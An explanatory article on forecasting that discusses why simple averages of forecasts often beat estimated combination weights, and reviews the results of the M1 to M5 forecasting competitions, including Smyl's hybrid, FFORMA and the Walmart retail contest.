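An average of forecasts can still be worse than its best member. Ebrahim and colleagues expected the average of Theta, automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA to beat each of the three in their simulations, but ARIMA alone had a lower average error. Many of the simulated series came from an ARIMA process, which gave that method an advantage it does not have on real data. With two years of data from the exponential smoothing process, all three methods did badly and so did their average, which had a MASE of 2.47. On 1,000 real M4 series with longer histories, tested at up to three forecast origins,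 the average beat every member, with an error of 0.907 against 0.923 for the best of them.

The classic study of combined forecasts is a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They had two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Granger (2001) later recalled that a simple average of the two had already beaten each one, which raised the question of whether unequal weights would do better still. Let v1 and v2 be the error variances and c the covariance of the errors. If both forecasts are unbiased, the best weight on the first one is

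w = (v2 − c) / (v1 + v2 − 2c)

and the second gets 1 − w. With the true variances and covariance, this combination can never be worse than the simple average or either forecast alone. Their main conclusion was that a combination could have a lower mean squared error than either original forecast.

### Why estimated weights often lose

In practice the forecaster has to estimate v1, v2 and c from past errors. In *Forecast combinations*, a survey of five decades of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report that simple averages have often beaten weights estimated this way. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

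In the earlier example, the two forecasts have equal error variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so the best weight is 0.5. If the forecaster estimates the weight from 20 past errors, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.34, so values of 0.2 or 0.8 are common. Estimating the weight raises the error variance of the combination from 0.90 to about 0.945, which loses nearly half of the benefit of combining.

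If the second forecast's errors are typically 10% larger than the first's, the best weight on the first is 0.73, which gives an error variance of 0.968, against 0.993 for the simple average. The best weight therefore reduces the variance by 2.5%, but estimating it from T past errors raises the variance by a proportion of about 1/T. The forecaster needs about 40 past errors to benefit from unequal weights. If the second forecast's errors are 30% larger, the best weight on it is negative, at about −0.07, because the correlation of 0.8 exceeds the ratio of the two typical errors, 1/1.3. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives this condition and also points out that the error of a forecast made today becomes known only when the horizon has passed, so with long horizons the weights have to rely on older errors.

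Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this estimation error. They supported a common recommendation to ignore the covariance and use w = v2 / (v1 + v2) if a forecaster wants weights at all. In the example with equal variances and 20 past errors, this weight has a standard deviation of only 0.07, a fifth of that of the weight that includes the covariance. It is slightly wrong when the variances differ, so using it again means accepting some bias in return for less estimation variance.

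The usual theory treats the weights as fixed numbers. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out what changes when they are random. If the weight is independent of the two forecasts, the variance increases by

variance of w × variance of the difference between the forecasts

If the weight and the forecasts depend on the same data, the combination can also be biased, even though neither forecast is. So "optimal" weights are not guaranteed to beat the simple average, or even a single forecast.

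*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead emphasizes the uncertainty in the fitted models. It shows that this uncertainty dominates in large samples, where estimating the weights adds almost nothing to it because the error variance changes very little near the best weight. In the example with equal variances, a weight that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.004 to the error variance. Standard tests are therefore unlikely to distinguish one set of weights from another. The two explanations apply to different sample sizes. With 20 past errors the estimated weights can be far off, while with thousands they are nearly right, but the gain may be too small to notice.

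Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, also found a small gain when they asked how much the best weights could improve on simple averaging if there were no estimation error. They used forecasts of American economic growth from a quarterly survey of professional forecasters, whose errors had similar variances and were positively correlated in every pair. They then drew random correlations with these properties, kept those for which no best weight was negative, and computed the loss from simple averaging. The vast majority of losses were below 5%. Estimating weights for m forecasts from T past errors adds a loss of about (m−1)/T. For seven forecasts and 100 past errors, this is 6%, which is larger than nearly all of the possible gains from using the best weights. Even with 200 past errors, the loss from estimation exceeded the gain in about 90% of cases.

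They also tested the weights on the real forecasters, using 6,648 groups of three who had all answered in the same 40 or more quarters. Estimated weights necessarily beat the average in every group on the data used to estimate them. On new data, the average did better in about half of the groups.

*Forecast combination when outcomes are difficult to predict* shows that the gain is even smaller when outcomes are very noisy. Suppose two forecasts miss the best possible one by independent errors with variances of 1 and 2, and the outcome itself has noise with a variance of 20. The best weights are two thirds and one third, but they lower the total error variance by only 0.4%, from 20.75 with equal weights to 20.67.

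Fitted weights also depend on the future resembling the past. Suppose a series has a constant level and independent noise with a variance of 1. The error variance is 1 for the long-run mean and 2 for the naive forecast, and the best weight on the naive forecast is zero. Their simple average has an error variance of 1.25. If the level then jumps by 10, the expected squared error one period later is about 101 for the mean, 26 for the average and 2 for the naive forecast. Compared with using the mean alone, equal weights raise the error variance by 25% while the level is constant and remove about three quarters of the expected squared error after the jump. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) argues more generally that a method which looked redundant can become the best one after a shift, so averaging over all the methods can be sensible. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists both such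 breaks and estimation error as causes of unstable weights.

### When weights are worth estimating

Estimated weights do better when some forecasts are much more useful than others. Elliott and Liao simulated pools of eight forecasts in which some had independent errors and the others were near-copies of each other that added nothing. The next table gives the mean squared error with 100 past errors. The last column is for a method that averages different subsets of the forecasts and keeps the average with the lowest past error.

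| Useful forecasts | Best possible | Estimated weights | Average of all | Average of chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| 5 of 8 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 7 of 8 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

If six of the eight forecasts are near-duplicates, they get three quarters of the weight in a simple average, so dropping most of them helps a lot. Searching for a good subset does more harm than good when only one forecast is superfluous. Wang and colleagues describe an automatic procedure for screening the pool before averaging, which first removes methods less accurate than Naive2 and then excludes pairs whose errors are highly correlated.

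*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined forecasts of the date of the season's first hard freeze and found that equal weights did worse than most estimated ones, the opposite of the forecast combination puzzle. One of the forecasts was only about as accurate as the historical distribution of freeze dates, so it should probably have had a much lower weight than the other.

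Another way to reduce the estimation error in a large collection is to learn the weights from many series at once. FFORMA, which came second in M4, does this with nine forecasting methods. It computes features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and a model trained on many series turns these features into weights. Ankile and Krange (2022) report in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* that FFORMA's OWA was 14% below that of a simple average of the same nine methods. That average is a weak benchmark, however, because the nine include the naive forecast, which got the least weight when Ankile and Krange computed the best weights in hindsight. In the much smaller M2 competition, a simple average had beaten weights based on the covariances of past errors.

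Recent work has more often narrowed the gap between estimated and equal weights than given either a clear lead. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) starts from the weights of Bates and Granger and uses the fact that forecast errors often persist. If a combined forecast was too low last time, it will probably be too low again, so part of the next error is predictable. The paper reports that, on the American survey data, correcting the simple average with a coefficient of about 0.5 often improved it noticeably. A similar correction made poor combinations with estimated weights competitive. Since both benefited, the result supports correcting recent errors as much as it supports estimating weights.

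*The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine exponential smoothing and ARIMA without a separate step to estimate the weights. On the public Monash collection, it beat an equal-weight average of two related networks, one for each family, in only 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. *From Many Models, One* (2025) updates the weights after each outcome and proves a limit on how far the total loss can exceed that of the best single model. This limit protects against a disastrous choice but doesn't guarantee an improvement over the simple average.

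A compromise is to move the estimated weights part of the way towards equality. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), a study of stock market forecasts, treats equal and optimal weights as the two extremes. In the simulation with eight forecasts, Elliott and Liao's version had almost the same error as the simple average when seven forecasts were useful (1.155 against 1.156) and a slightly lower error when only two were (1.70 against 1.74).

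### Mean or median of the forecasts

A program can combine several forecasts by taking their median instead of their mean. If four methods forecast sales of 100, 104, 108 and 400, the mean is 178 and the median is 106. This applies the protection against outliers from the earlier sections to forecasts instead of past values.

The median's protection reduces accuracy only slightly when all the methods work. For four independent forecasts with normal errors, the median's error variance is 19% higher than the mean's. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the four forecasts share most of their error, and the median's error variance is only about 1% higher. For three forecasts with the same correlation, it is about 3% higher.

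*A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes an M4 entry that took the median of four methods' forecasts and came sixth, close behind the second-placed entry. The methods were automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA, a version of Theta that tunes its settings to each series, and complex exponential smoothing, which can follow curved trends. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the program discards the highest and lowest at every step. It also sets negative forecasts to zero. The table shows how much higher the alternatives' errors were than the median's.

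| Alternative | sMAPE, all series | MASE, all series | sMAPE, hourly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 7.1% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Complex exponential smoothing | 8.5% | 9.6% | 124.2% |
| ARIMA | 6.7% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Tuned Theta | 2.6% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of the four | 0.3% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from combining forecasts. The choice between median and mean hardly mattered overall, but it did matter for the hourly series, where complex exponential smoothing often failed and distorted the mean. M4 had few hourly series, so this barely affects the overall figures.

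The method is simple to describe, but it fits four models to every series. On simulated monthly data, this took Petropoulos and Svetunkov about 2 to 4.5 seconds per series on a laptop, depending on the length of the series. At that speed, 100,000 series would take about two to five days on that laptop without parallel processing. Computing a median of past values for all of them takes seconds.

Ebrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that the mean of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA did slightly better than the median. Over all their simulated processes and lengths, the mean had an average MASE of 1.66, against 1.71 for the median. With only three methods, the median fails when two of them fail in the same direction. If two miss a seasonal peak and the third does not, the median misses it too, while the mean still gives the good forecast a third of the weight.

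The absolute error of the mean also can never exceed the average absolute error of the forecasts it combines, a guarantee the median lacks. Suppose the outcome is 0 and the forecasts are 0, 10 and 10. Their average error is 6.7, and their mean is also off by 6.7, but their median is off by 10.

Wang and colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed on whether to combine forecasts with the mean or the median. Some favoured the mean, some the median, and one found no significant difference. The disagreement goes back to the first well-known example, Francis Galton's 1906 collection of 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. Galton recommended the median, which was within nine pounds of the true weight, although the mean was also remarkably close. When nobody checks the individual forecasts, the better choice depends on how the methods fail. The median is safer if single methods occasionally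 produce wild forecasts. If several methods tend to make the same mistake, the mean is better because a forecast that avoids the mistake has more influence on it.

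## What did the M-competitions from 1979 to 2018 show about complex methods?

The M-competitions used real series to test whether complex models gain more accuracy than they lose through estimation error. From 1979 to the early 1990s, the complex methods tested were on average no more accurate than simple exponential smoothing. In 2018 a complex method won, with an sMAPE 9% lower than the Comb benchmark's and 16% lower than Naive2's.

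### The 1979 study

In the 1970s, many statisticians regarded the Box–Jenkins method as the best way to forecast a single series. An analyst studies a plot of the series and its autocorrelations, chooses an ARIMA model, estimates it, checks whether the errors still contain a pattern, and starts again if they do. *Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) compared methods on 111 series and found that the simple ones did at least as well as Box–Jenkins. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that, measured by MAPE, Naive2 was 1.4% more accurate than Box–Jenkins and simple smoothing 2.61% more accurate. These are probably percentage points, like the M3 figures in the same passage.

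Hyndman describes the study's hostile reception at the Royal Statistical Society. Maurice Priestley argued that a technique's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify it. On this view, a correctly identified ARIMA model cannot forecast worse than simple smoothing. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the empirical evidence contradicted his theory. The theory also assumes that the future follows the same process as the past and that the analyst knows the parameters.

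Other critics questioned how well the authors had applied the methods. W. G. Gilchrist wondered whether they had obtained the starting errors for the ARIMA models properly, and Chris Chatfield suggested that they were more comfortable with simple procedures than with Box–Jenkins. A 1974 comparison by Paul Newbold and Clive Granger on 106 series had favoured Box–Jenkins, so the authors' skill was a plausible explanation for the different result. A larger test with a specialist applying each method could check this explanation.

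### M1: 1,001 series and seven experts

In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) compared 24 methods on 617 monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly series, each with 9 to 132 observations. Seven experts each ran the methods in their own field. Box–Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so its expert forecast only every ninth series, 111 in total. At that rate, one analyst working full time would need about 50 years to forecast the 100,000 series in M4.

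Simple smoothing of the seasonally adjusted series had the lowest MAPE overall. The M1 organisers also ranked the methods on each series and compared simple smoothing with seven strong methods, including Box–Jenkins. Over all the data, none of the seven had an average rank significantly different from that of simple smoothing. Holt's method, which projects a trend, ranked about one place better than simple smoothing among 21 methods on yearly series, but slightly worse on monthly series. Projecting a trend therefore helped on yearly data, where trends are large relative to the noise.

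M1's first main conclusion was that complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. The second was that the ranking of methods depends on the accuracy measure, which affects how ARIMA is judged. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) later applied modern software to the M1 data in *Forecasting in social settings*.

| Method, M1 data | MAPE | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
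| Naive2 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 1.52 |
| Simple smoothing, adjusted series | 17.0 | 15.4 | 1.46 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 18.9 | 16.3 | 1.38 |

Simple smoothing beat Naive2 by 4% on MAPE and MASE and by 7% on sMAPE. Automatic ARIMA was 11% worse than simple smoothing on MAPE but 5% better on MASE. MAPE was the main measure in M1, so part of the case against ARIMA came from the choice of score. But the automatic ARIMA software did not exist in 1982, and the human expert's models may have been worse than the ones it produces.

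### The commentary on M1

*Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) published the views of seven outside experts. One of them, Robert McLaughlin, compared 15 methods on 68 monthly series. The plain naive forecast had a MAPE of 20.0%, and the best method's error was 38% lower. But only six of the 15 methods beat Naive2, a naive forecast of the seasonally adjusted series, so McLaughlin concluded that the methods had done well only by forecasting the seasonal pattern. Naive2 is therefore a much more demanding baseline than the plain naive forecast on monthly data.

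Newbold, whose own comparison had favoured Box–Jenkins, made the most far-reaching criticisms. A program produced the forecasts for 22 of the 24 methods without human intervention. He thought real forecasters would plot the data, look for outliers and think about the subject, even if they could examine only a sample of a large collection. He therefore doubted that the contest compared methods as people actually use them. Gwilym Jenkins had made a similar point in the 1970s, saying that the human brain builds models best. Hyndman replies that later experience has disproved this where enough data are available. Automatic methods are also the relevant ones for someone who has to forecast 100,000 series, although Newbold's advice to inspect a sample remains sound.

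Newbold also objected to the statistics. M1 averaged squared errors without scaling them, a problem that later contests avoided. The series were also not a random sample of any population, so he saw no basis for formal significance tests. The M1 organisers had conceded that the sample was not random, but said they had chosen series to cover a wide range of sources, periods and types. They had also conceded that their analysis of variance wrongly assumed normal errors, and they addressed this by comparing ranks, which does not require that assumption.

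Commentators on M1 disagreed about combining forecasts. The competition included a plain average of six methods and a weighted average based on the covariances of their past errors, and the plain average did better. Michael Geurts thought the contest showed that the plain average was the best model. Everette Gardner disagreed, because it did not beat all six methods on median or squared errors and using it required maintaining all six. He was more impressed by a complex method from Rudolf Lewandowski, which was the most accurate at long horizons. Gardner attributed this to the method's forecast trend, which usually shrank with the horizon, while methods with a straight trend overshot. Damped-trend smoothing later provided the same feature with one extra parameter.

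### M2 and M3

M2, published in 1993, used only 29 series, but it addressed part of Newbold's criticism by letting forecasters use their judgment and ask the participating companies for information. According to Makridakis and Petropoulos, its findings were similar to those of M1.

*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) extended the test to 3,003 yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series, with 14 to 126 observations each. The Theta method had the lowest sMAPE (13.01%), followed by two commercial packages, ForecastPro (13.19%) and ForecastX (13.49%). The only neural network did relatively poorly.

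Makridakis and Petropoulos state that Theta was "2.46% more accurate" than Naive2, 1.31% more accurate than simple smoothing and 1% more accurate than Box–Jenkins. These figures are differences in percentage points of sMAPE. For example, ForecastPro's automatic Box–Jenkins entry scored 14.01%, compared with 13.01% for Theta. The table's errors for Naive2 and simple smoothing are Theta's score plus the stated differences.

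| Method, M3 | sMAPE | Theta's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 15.47% | 15.9% |
| Simple smoothing | 14.32% | 9.1% |
| Automatic Box–Jenkins | 14.01% | 7.1% |
| Theta | 13.01% | |

Theta's lead over Naive2 was therefore 16% in relative terms, far more than "2.46%" suggests.

The organisers said that M3 supported their earlier conclusions, but Hyndman points out that its two best methods, Theta and ForecastPro, were not obviously simple. The original description of Theta was complicated, and Hyndman and Billah showed only in 2003 that it amounts to simple smoothing with a trend. ForecastPro chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models for each series, which is not a simple rule. M3 is better evidence against elaborate models for single short series than for simplicity in general.

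One commentator objected that the M3 results did not include significance tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, later tested significance by comparing each method with the best one and with the mean. They found significant differences in accuracy and confirmed that accuracy was unrelated to complexity. But they concluded that M3 had not proved its claim that a combination beats the methods it combines, a point that Gardner had raised about M1.

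In 2006, Sven Crone organised a contest to test neural networks again, using 111 of the monthly M3 series. It attracted more than 60 algorithms, but according to Hyndman none of them outperformed the original M3 entrants. The longest series had only 126 observations, which he considers too few to fit a good neural network.

### M4: 100,000 series

M4 had over thirty times as many series as M3 and added weekly, daily and hourly data. *The M4 Competition* (2020) compares 61 methods. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (2020) describes ten predictions that the organisers registered two and a half months before the contest ended. In their 1983 commentary, Armstrong and Lusk had asked for hypotheses to be stated in advance, because results are easier to interpret that way.

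The table gives the organisers' scores for the main benchmarks and three of the leading entries.

| Method, M4 | sMAPE | Compared with Naive2 | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 13.56% | | 1.000 |
| Holt's method | 13.77% | 1.6% higher | 0.971 |
| Simple smoothing | 13.09% | 3.5% lower | 0.975 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 12.66% | 6.7% lower | 0.907 |
| Comb | 12.55% | 7.4% lower | 0.898 |
| Theta | 12.31% | 9.3% lower | 0.897 |
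| Median of four methods (6th) | 11.89% | 12.4% lower | 0.848 |
| FFORMA (2nd) | 11.72% | 13.6% lower | 0.838 |
| Smyl's hybrid (1st) | 11.37% | 16.1% lower | 0.821 |

Comb's error was 4.7% below the average error of the three smoothing methods it combines, but less than 1% below that of damped-trend smoothing alone. Damped-trend smoothing therefore achieved most of Comb's improvement over simple smoothing by itself. Holt's method, whose trend never flattens, had a higher sMAPE than Naive2, which has no trend.

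The winner's error was 16.1% lower than Naive2's (11.37 against 13.56). Makridakis and Petropoulos give the improvement as 19.3%, which is the difference as a percentage of the winner's error. Their figure for the improvement over Comb, 9.4%, is a percentage of Comb's error, so it is not comparable with the 19.3%.

When calculated the same way for both contests, Theta's lead over Naive2 in M3 (15.9%) was about as large as the hybrid's in M4 (16.1%). The lead appears to jump from 2.46% to 19.3% only because the first figure is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative difference. But the M4 series left less room for improvement, since Theta's error on them was only 9.3% lower than Naive2's. The hybrid's error on those same series was 7.6% lower than Theta's, which does show progress.

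Sources differ slightly on how many entries beat Comb, an average of three smoothing methods. Makridakis and Petropoulos count sixteen, with an average improvement of 4.49% in sMAPE. The University of Nicosia, which organised the contest, refers to the 17 most accurate methods, 12 of which combined mostly statistical methods. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports 49 competitors, so about two thirds failed to beat Comb.

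The failures included all six entries that used only machine learning, and just one of the six beat Naive2. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos suggest two reasons. These methods have many parameters to estimate, but the series rarely have more than a few hundred observations. Their designers also have to make many choices using noisy validation data. These are the same problems with estimation and model selection that the previous section described, on a larger scale.

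### How Smyl's hybrid worked

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a method that gives each series its own smoothing parameters but shares a neural network among many series. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes how it works. For a series with one seasonal pattern, it goes through these steps:

1. Track a level L and seasonal factors S with smoothing formulas, using this series' own α, β and starting factors:

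   L(t) = α × y(t) / S(t) + (1−α) × L(t−1)

   S(t+m) = β × y(t) / L(t) + (1−β) × S(t)

2. Take a window of recent values, divide them by the latest level and by their seasonal factors, and take logarithms. Every series now has values near zero, whether it counts dozens or millions.
3. Feed these values into a recurrent network, together with the type of data, such as finance or demographic. The network produces one number N(h) for each step of the horizon.
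4. Convert these numbers back into forecasts:

   F(T+h) = exp(N(h)) × L(T) × S(T+h)

Suppose a quarterly series has a level of 200 and its next two seasonal factors are 0.9 and 1.3. If the network produces 0.01 and 0.02, the forecasts are 182 and 265. The smoothing formulas contain no trend, so the network supplies one, which can flatten or bend.

The same algorithm adjusts the smoothing parameters and the network's weights together to reduce the forecast error. Ordinary preprocessing would remove seasonality first and pass any errors from that step on to the network. Each quarterly series has only six parameters of its own, two smoothing coefficients and four starting seasonal factors, while the network's weights are learned from thousands of series.

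Several details had a substantial effect. The forecasts came out too high because the network was trained on logarithms while the contest scored ordinary values. Smyl corrected this bias by aiming slightly below the median, typically at the 45th to 49th percentile. He also penalised fluctuations in the level, because a smooth level stopped the network from fitting spurious seasonal patterns, and he thought the method might not have won without this penalty. For the final forecasts, he averaged over several training runs and over the last few passes through the data in each run.

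For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly data, Smyl also trained several networks at once and let them specialise in different series. Each network started with a random subset of the series. After each round of training, the program reassigned every series to the networks that had forecast it best. The final forecast for each series was the average of those networks' forecasts. In his earlier work on monthly M3 data, this method had lowered the error by about 3%, although the gain was not stable.

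Smyl's earlier experiments on M3 help explain the design. His pure neural networks beat the classical methods on yearly series but not on monthly ones, and his extended smoothing models were more accurate than his networks in every category. The smoothing formulas handled seasonality for the network. This was especially useful in M4, where the series had no dates, so a network could not learn which values belonged to December.

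### How the second-placed method chose its weights

FFORMA, from researchers at the University of A Coruña and Monash University, learns its weights for the standard forecasts in a rehearsal:

1. Hide the last part of each known series, and forecast it with every method in the pool.
2. Record each method's error, and compute the features of the remaining history.
3. Train decision trees to turn the features into weights that sum to one, so that the weighted average of the methods' errors is as small as possible over all series.
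4. Compute the features of the full series, and use the resulting weights to combine new forecasts.

For example, three methods may have rehearsal errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 on a series. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted error is 1.00. Changing the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.91, so the trees learn to give the first method more weight on series with similar features.

Both leading entries therefore learned from many series at once, which spreads a complex model's estimation error over the whole collection. It is less clear how much of their lead came from this, because both also averaged many forecasts. The sixth-placed entry, the median of four standard methods, did not learn across series, yet its OWA was only about 1% higher than FFORMA's and 3% higher than the hybrid's. Careful combination of good local methods accounts for most of FFORMA's gain over Comb and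 about two thirds of the hybrid's.

The two leading methods in M4 also had better prediction intervals, with their 95% intervals covering close to 95% of outcomes. When Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos applied automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA to the M1 and M3 data, coverage fell as low as 76.8%, while FFORMA averaged 94.5%. Coverage matters for setting safety stocks, but point forecast scores do not measure it.

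### Results by frequency

The overall M4 scores mostly reflect yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which made up 95% of the series. The table gives the organisers' sMAPE, in percent, for each frequency.

| Frequency | Series | Naive2 | Comb | FFORMA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 16.34 | 14.85 | 13.53 | 13.18 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 11.01 | 10.18 | 9.73 | 9.68 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 14.43 | 13.43 | 12.64 | 12.13 |
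| Weekly | 359 | 9.16 | 8.94 | 7.63 | 7.82 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 3.05 | 2.98 | 3.10 | 3.17 |
| Hourly | 414 | 18.38 | 22.05 | 11.51 | 9.33 |

On daily series, repeating the last value beat both leading entries, and the hybrid's error was 4% higher than the naive forecast's. The benchmarks treated daily data as non-seasonal, so Naive2 and the plain naive forecast are the same here. Castle and colleagues found almost no weekly pattern in these series and very high persistence. The series therefore behave much like random walks, which suit the naive forecast. Smyl admits that his hybrid underperformed on daily and weekly data because he had concentrated on the three large groups of series. After the contest, he brought the daily and weekly forecasts up to the level of the best benchmarks by letting the smoothing coefficients adapt faster during training.

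Hourly series gave the opposite result. The plain naive forecast had an error of 43.0%, because it extends the last hour's value, perhaps from the middle of the night, over the next two days. Seasonal adjustment lowered this to 18.4%, and copying the same hour of the previous day had an error of 13.9%. Comb did worse than either of these because Holt's method, one of its parts, extrapolated trends over 48 hours and had an error of 29.2%. The hybrid tracked both the daily and the weekly cycle, and its error was a third lower than the error from copying the previous day.

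On hourly data, the apparent benefit of the complex method therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Its error was 78% lower than the plain naive forecast's, but only 33% lower than that of the seasonal rule, which also estimates no parameters.

### New methods on old data

Simple methods may have done well before M4 because the old series contained no further patterns, or because the complex methods of the time could not find them. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos ran the same methods on the data from all three large contests, which makes it possible to distinguish these explanations. The next table shows how far each method's sMAPE was below Naive2's.

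| Method | M1 data | M3 data | M4 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing, adjusted series | 7% | 12% | 5% |
| Theta | 1% higher | 17% | 8% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2% | 11% | 6% |
| Average of the last two | 8% | 17% | 9% |
| FFORMA | 13% | 20% | 13% |

FFORMA was the most accurate on all three collections, so the M1 series contained more predictable structure than the methods of 1982 could use. The outcomes had been public for decades when researchers designed FFORMA, so this was not a blind test. The average of automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA achieved between 59% and 84% of FFORMA's improvement over Naive2, and it is easier and faster to compute. Theta won M3 but was slightly worse than Naive2 on the M1 data, so a method that wins one contest may not do well on other data.

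### How far the results apply to other series

Newbold's point about sampling applies to all the contests. M1 and M3 contained only positive values, and M4 excluded intermittent series, so all three provide little evidence about products that sell a few times a month. M5 later tested methods on such series. An organisation with mostly daily data would also draw a different conclusion from M4's daily series than from its overall ranking.

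Adding more series does not always make a ranking of methods more reliable. When Castle and colleagues moved the forecast origin through the yearly data, the average scores varied about as much in M4, with 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, with 645. A recession or a boom affects thousands of series at once, so their errors do not average out as independent errors would. Significance tests that treat the series as independent can therefore overstate the evidence that one method is better than another.

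Entrants also weren't told what each series measured. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos acknowledge that this may favour combinations of methods over models chosen for each series by someone who knows the subject. They cite evidence that selecting one method can beat combining several when conditions are stable or one method is clearly dominant. A company that knows its own promotions and holidays has information that no M4 entrant could use.

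### What the organisers concluded

The common summary of the M-competitions, that simple methods win, fairly describes the average results up to M2, but the organisers no longer hold this view. Makridakis and Petropoulos call the decades after 1979 a "forecasting winter" and write that M4 proved complex methods to be much more accurate than simple ones. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Decision Makers Should Rely on Hybrid Forecasting Models*, Makridakis and Smyl likewise say that sophisticated methods had a significant edge in M4, but that pure machine learning did worse than standard statistical methods.

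Their new conclusion is correct for the best entries, but 9.4% is a generous estimate of what a company would gain by replacing Comb with a complex method. It is the margin of the best of 49 entries, chosen after the results were known. The sixteen entries that beat Comb did so by 4.49% on average, which is a more cautious estimate, although these too were selected for their success. Developing a complex method can also take a lot of computing time. One M4 participant told the organisers of running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months to choose a method.

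## How hard are simple methods to beat in retail forecasting?

Daily sales of one product in one shop are low, noisy and often zero, so a model can learn little from a single series. But a retailer has thousands of related series covering the same dates and knows its future prices and holidays, which gives a global model much more to learn from than it had in M4. The M5 contest of 2020 tested both kinds of method on Walmart's sales of 3,049 products in ten shops in California, Texas and Wisconsin.

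### The M5 results

The contest attracted 5,507 teams. Each team forecast 30,490 product-store series for 28 days, and the organisers added up these forecasts to get the 12,350 totals. The organisers ranked the teams by WRMSSE, a squared-error score that rewards forecasts of the mean.

The most accurate of the 24 benchmarks was ES_bu (exponential smoothing, bottom-up). It forecasts each product-store series with automatic exponential smoothing, with or without a weekly seasonal pattern, and adds up the forecasts to get those for departments, shops and all ten shops together. It uses only each series' own past sales, not prices, events or data on other products.

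Makridakis and colleagues report that 48.4% of the teams beat the naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast and only 7.5%, or 415 teams, beat ES_bu. Yet the winner's error was 22.4% lower than ES_bu's, and each of the top 50 teams' errors was at least 14% lower. Of the 415 teams, 249 improved on ES_bu by more than 5% and 106 by more than 10%, so their median gain was between 5% and 10%.

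The winner, YeonJun Im, was a South Korean undergraduate with little forecasting experience. He used LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, which builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs included past sales, prices, promotions and calendar events. He trained separate models for each shop and for each category and department within it. He made a recursive version of each model, which uses its forecast for one day as an input for the next, and a direct version, which never uses its own forecasts as inputs. There were 220 models in total, and the forecast for each series was the plain average of six of them.

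### The gain at each level of aggregation

The table gives the organisers' WRMSSE for six of the twelve levels and the average over all twelve.

| Level | Series | Naive | Seasonal naive | Simple smoothing | ES_bu | Winner | Winner's gain over ES_bu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1.967 | 0.560 | 0.921 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Shop | 10 | 1.880 | 0.718 | 0.944 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
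| Department | 7 | 1.914 | 0.708 | 0.983 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
| Department in one shop | 70 | 1.764 | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.479 | 1.223 | 1.071 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in one shop | 30,490 | 1.253 | 1.176 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average of all levels | 42,840 | 1.752 | 0.847 | 0.969 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

Compared with ES_bu, the winner more than halved the error on total sales but reduced it by only 3% for individual products in individual shops. All twelve levels have equal weight in the final score, so the top nine, which contain just 154 series, determine three quarters of it. On average, the winner's error was 33% lower than ES_bu's on the top nine levels and 4% lower on the bottom three.

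The gain shrinks because errors specific to each product largely cancel in a sum, while shared errors accumulate. Suppose the errors on 1,000 products each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.01. The error on the sum then has a variance of 10,990, of which 10,000 comes from the part that all the products share. A method that removes this shared part lowers the typical error on the sum by 70%, but the typical error on a single product by only 0.5%. A holiday that raises sales of every product by a few percent is one source of shared error.

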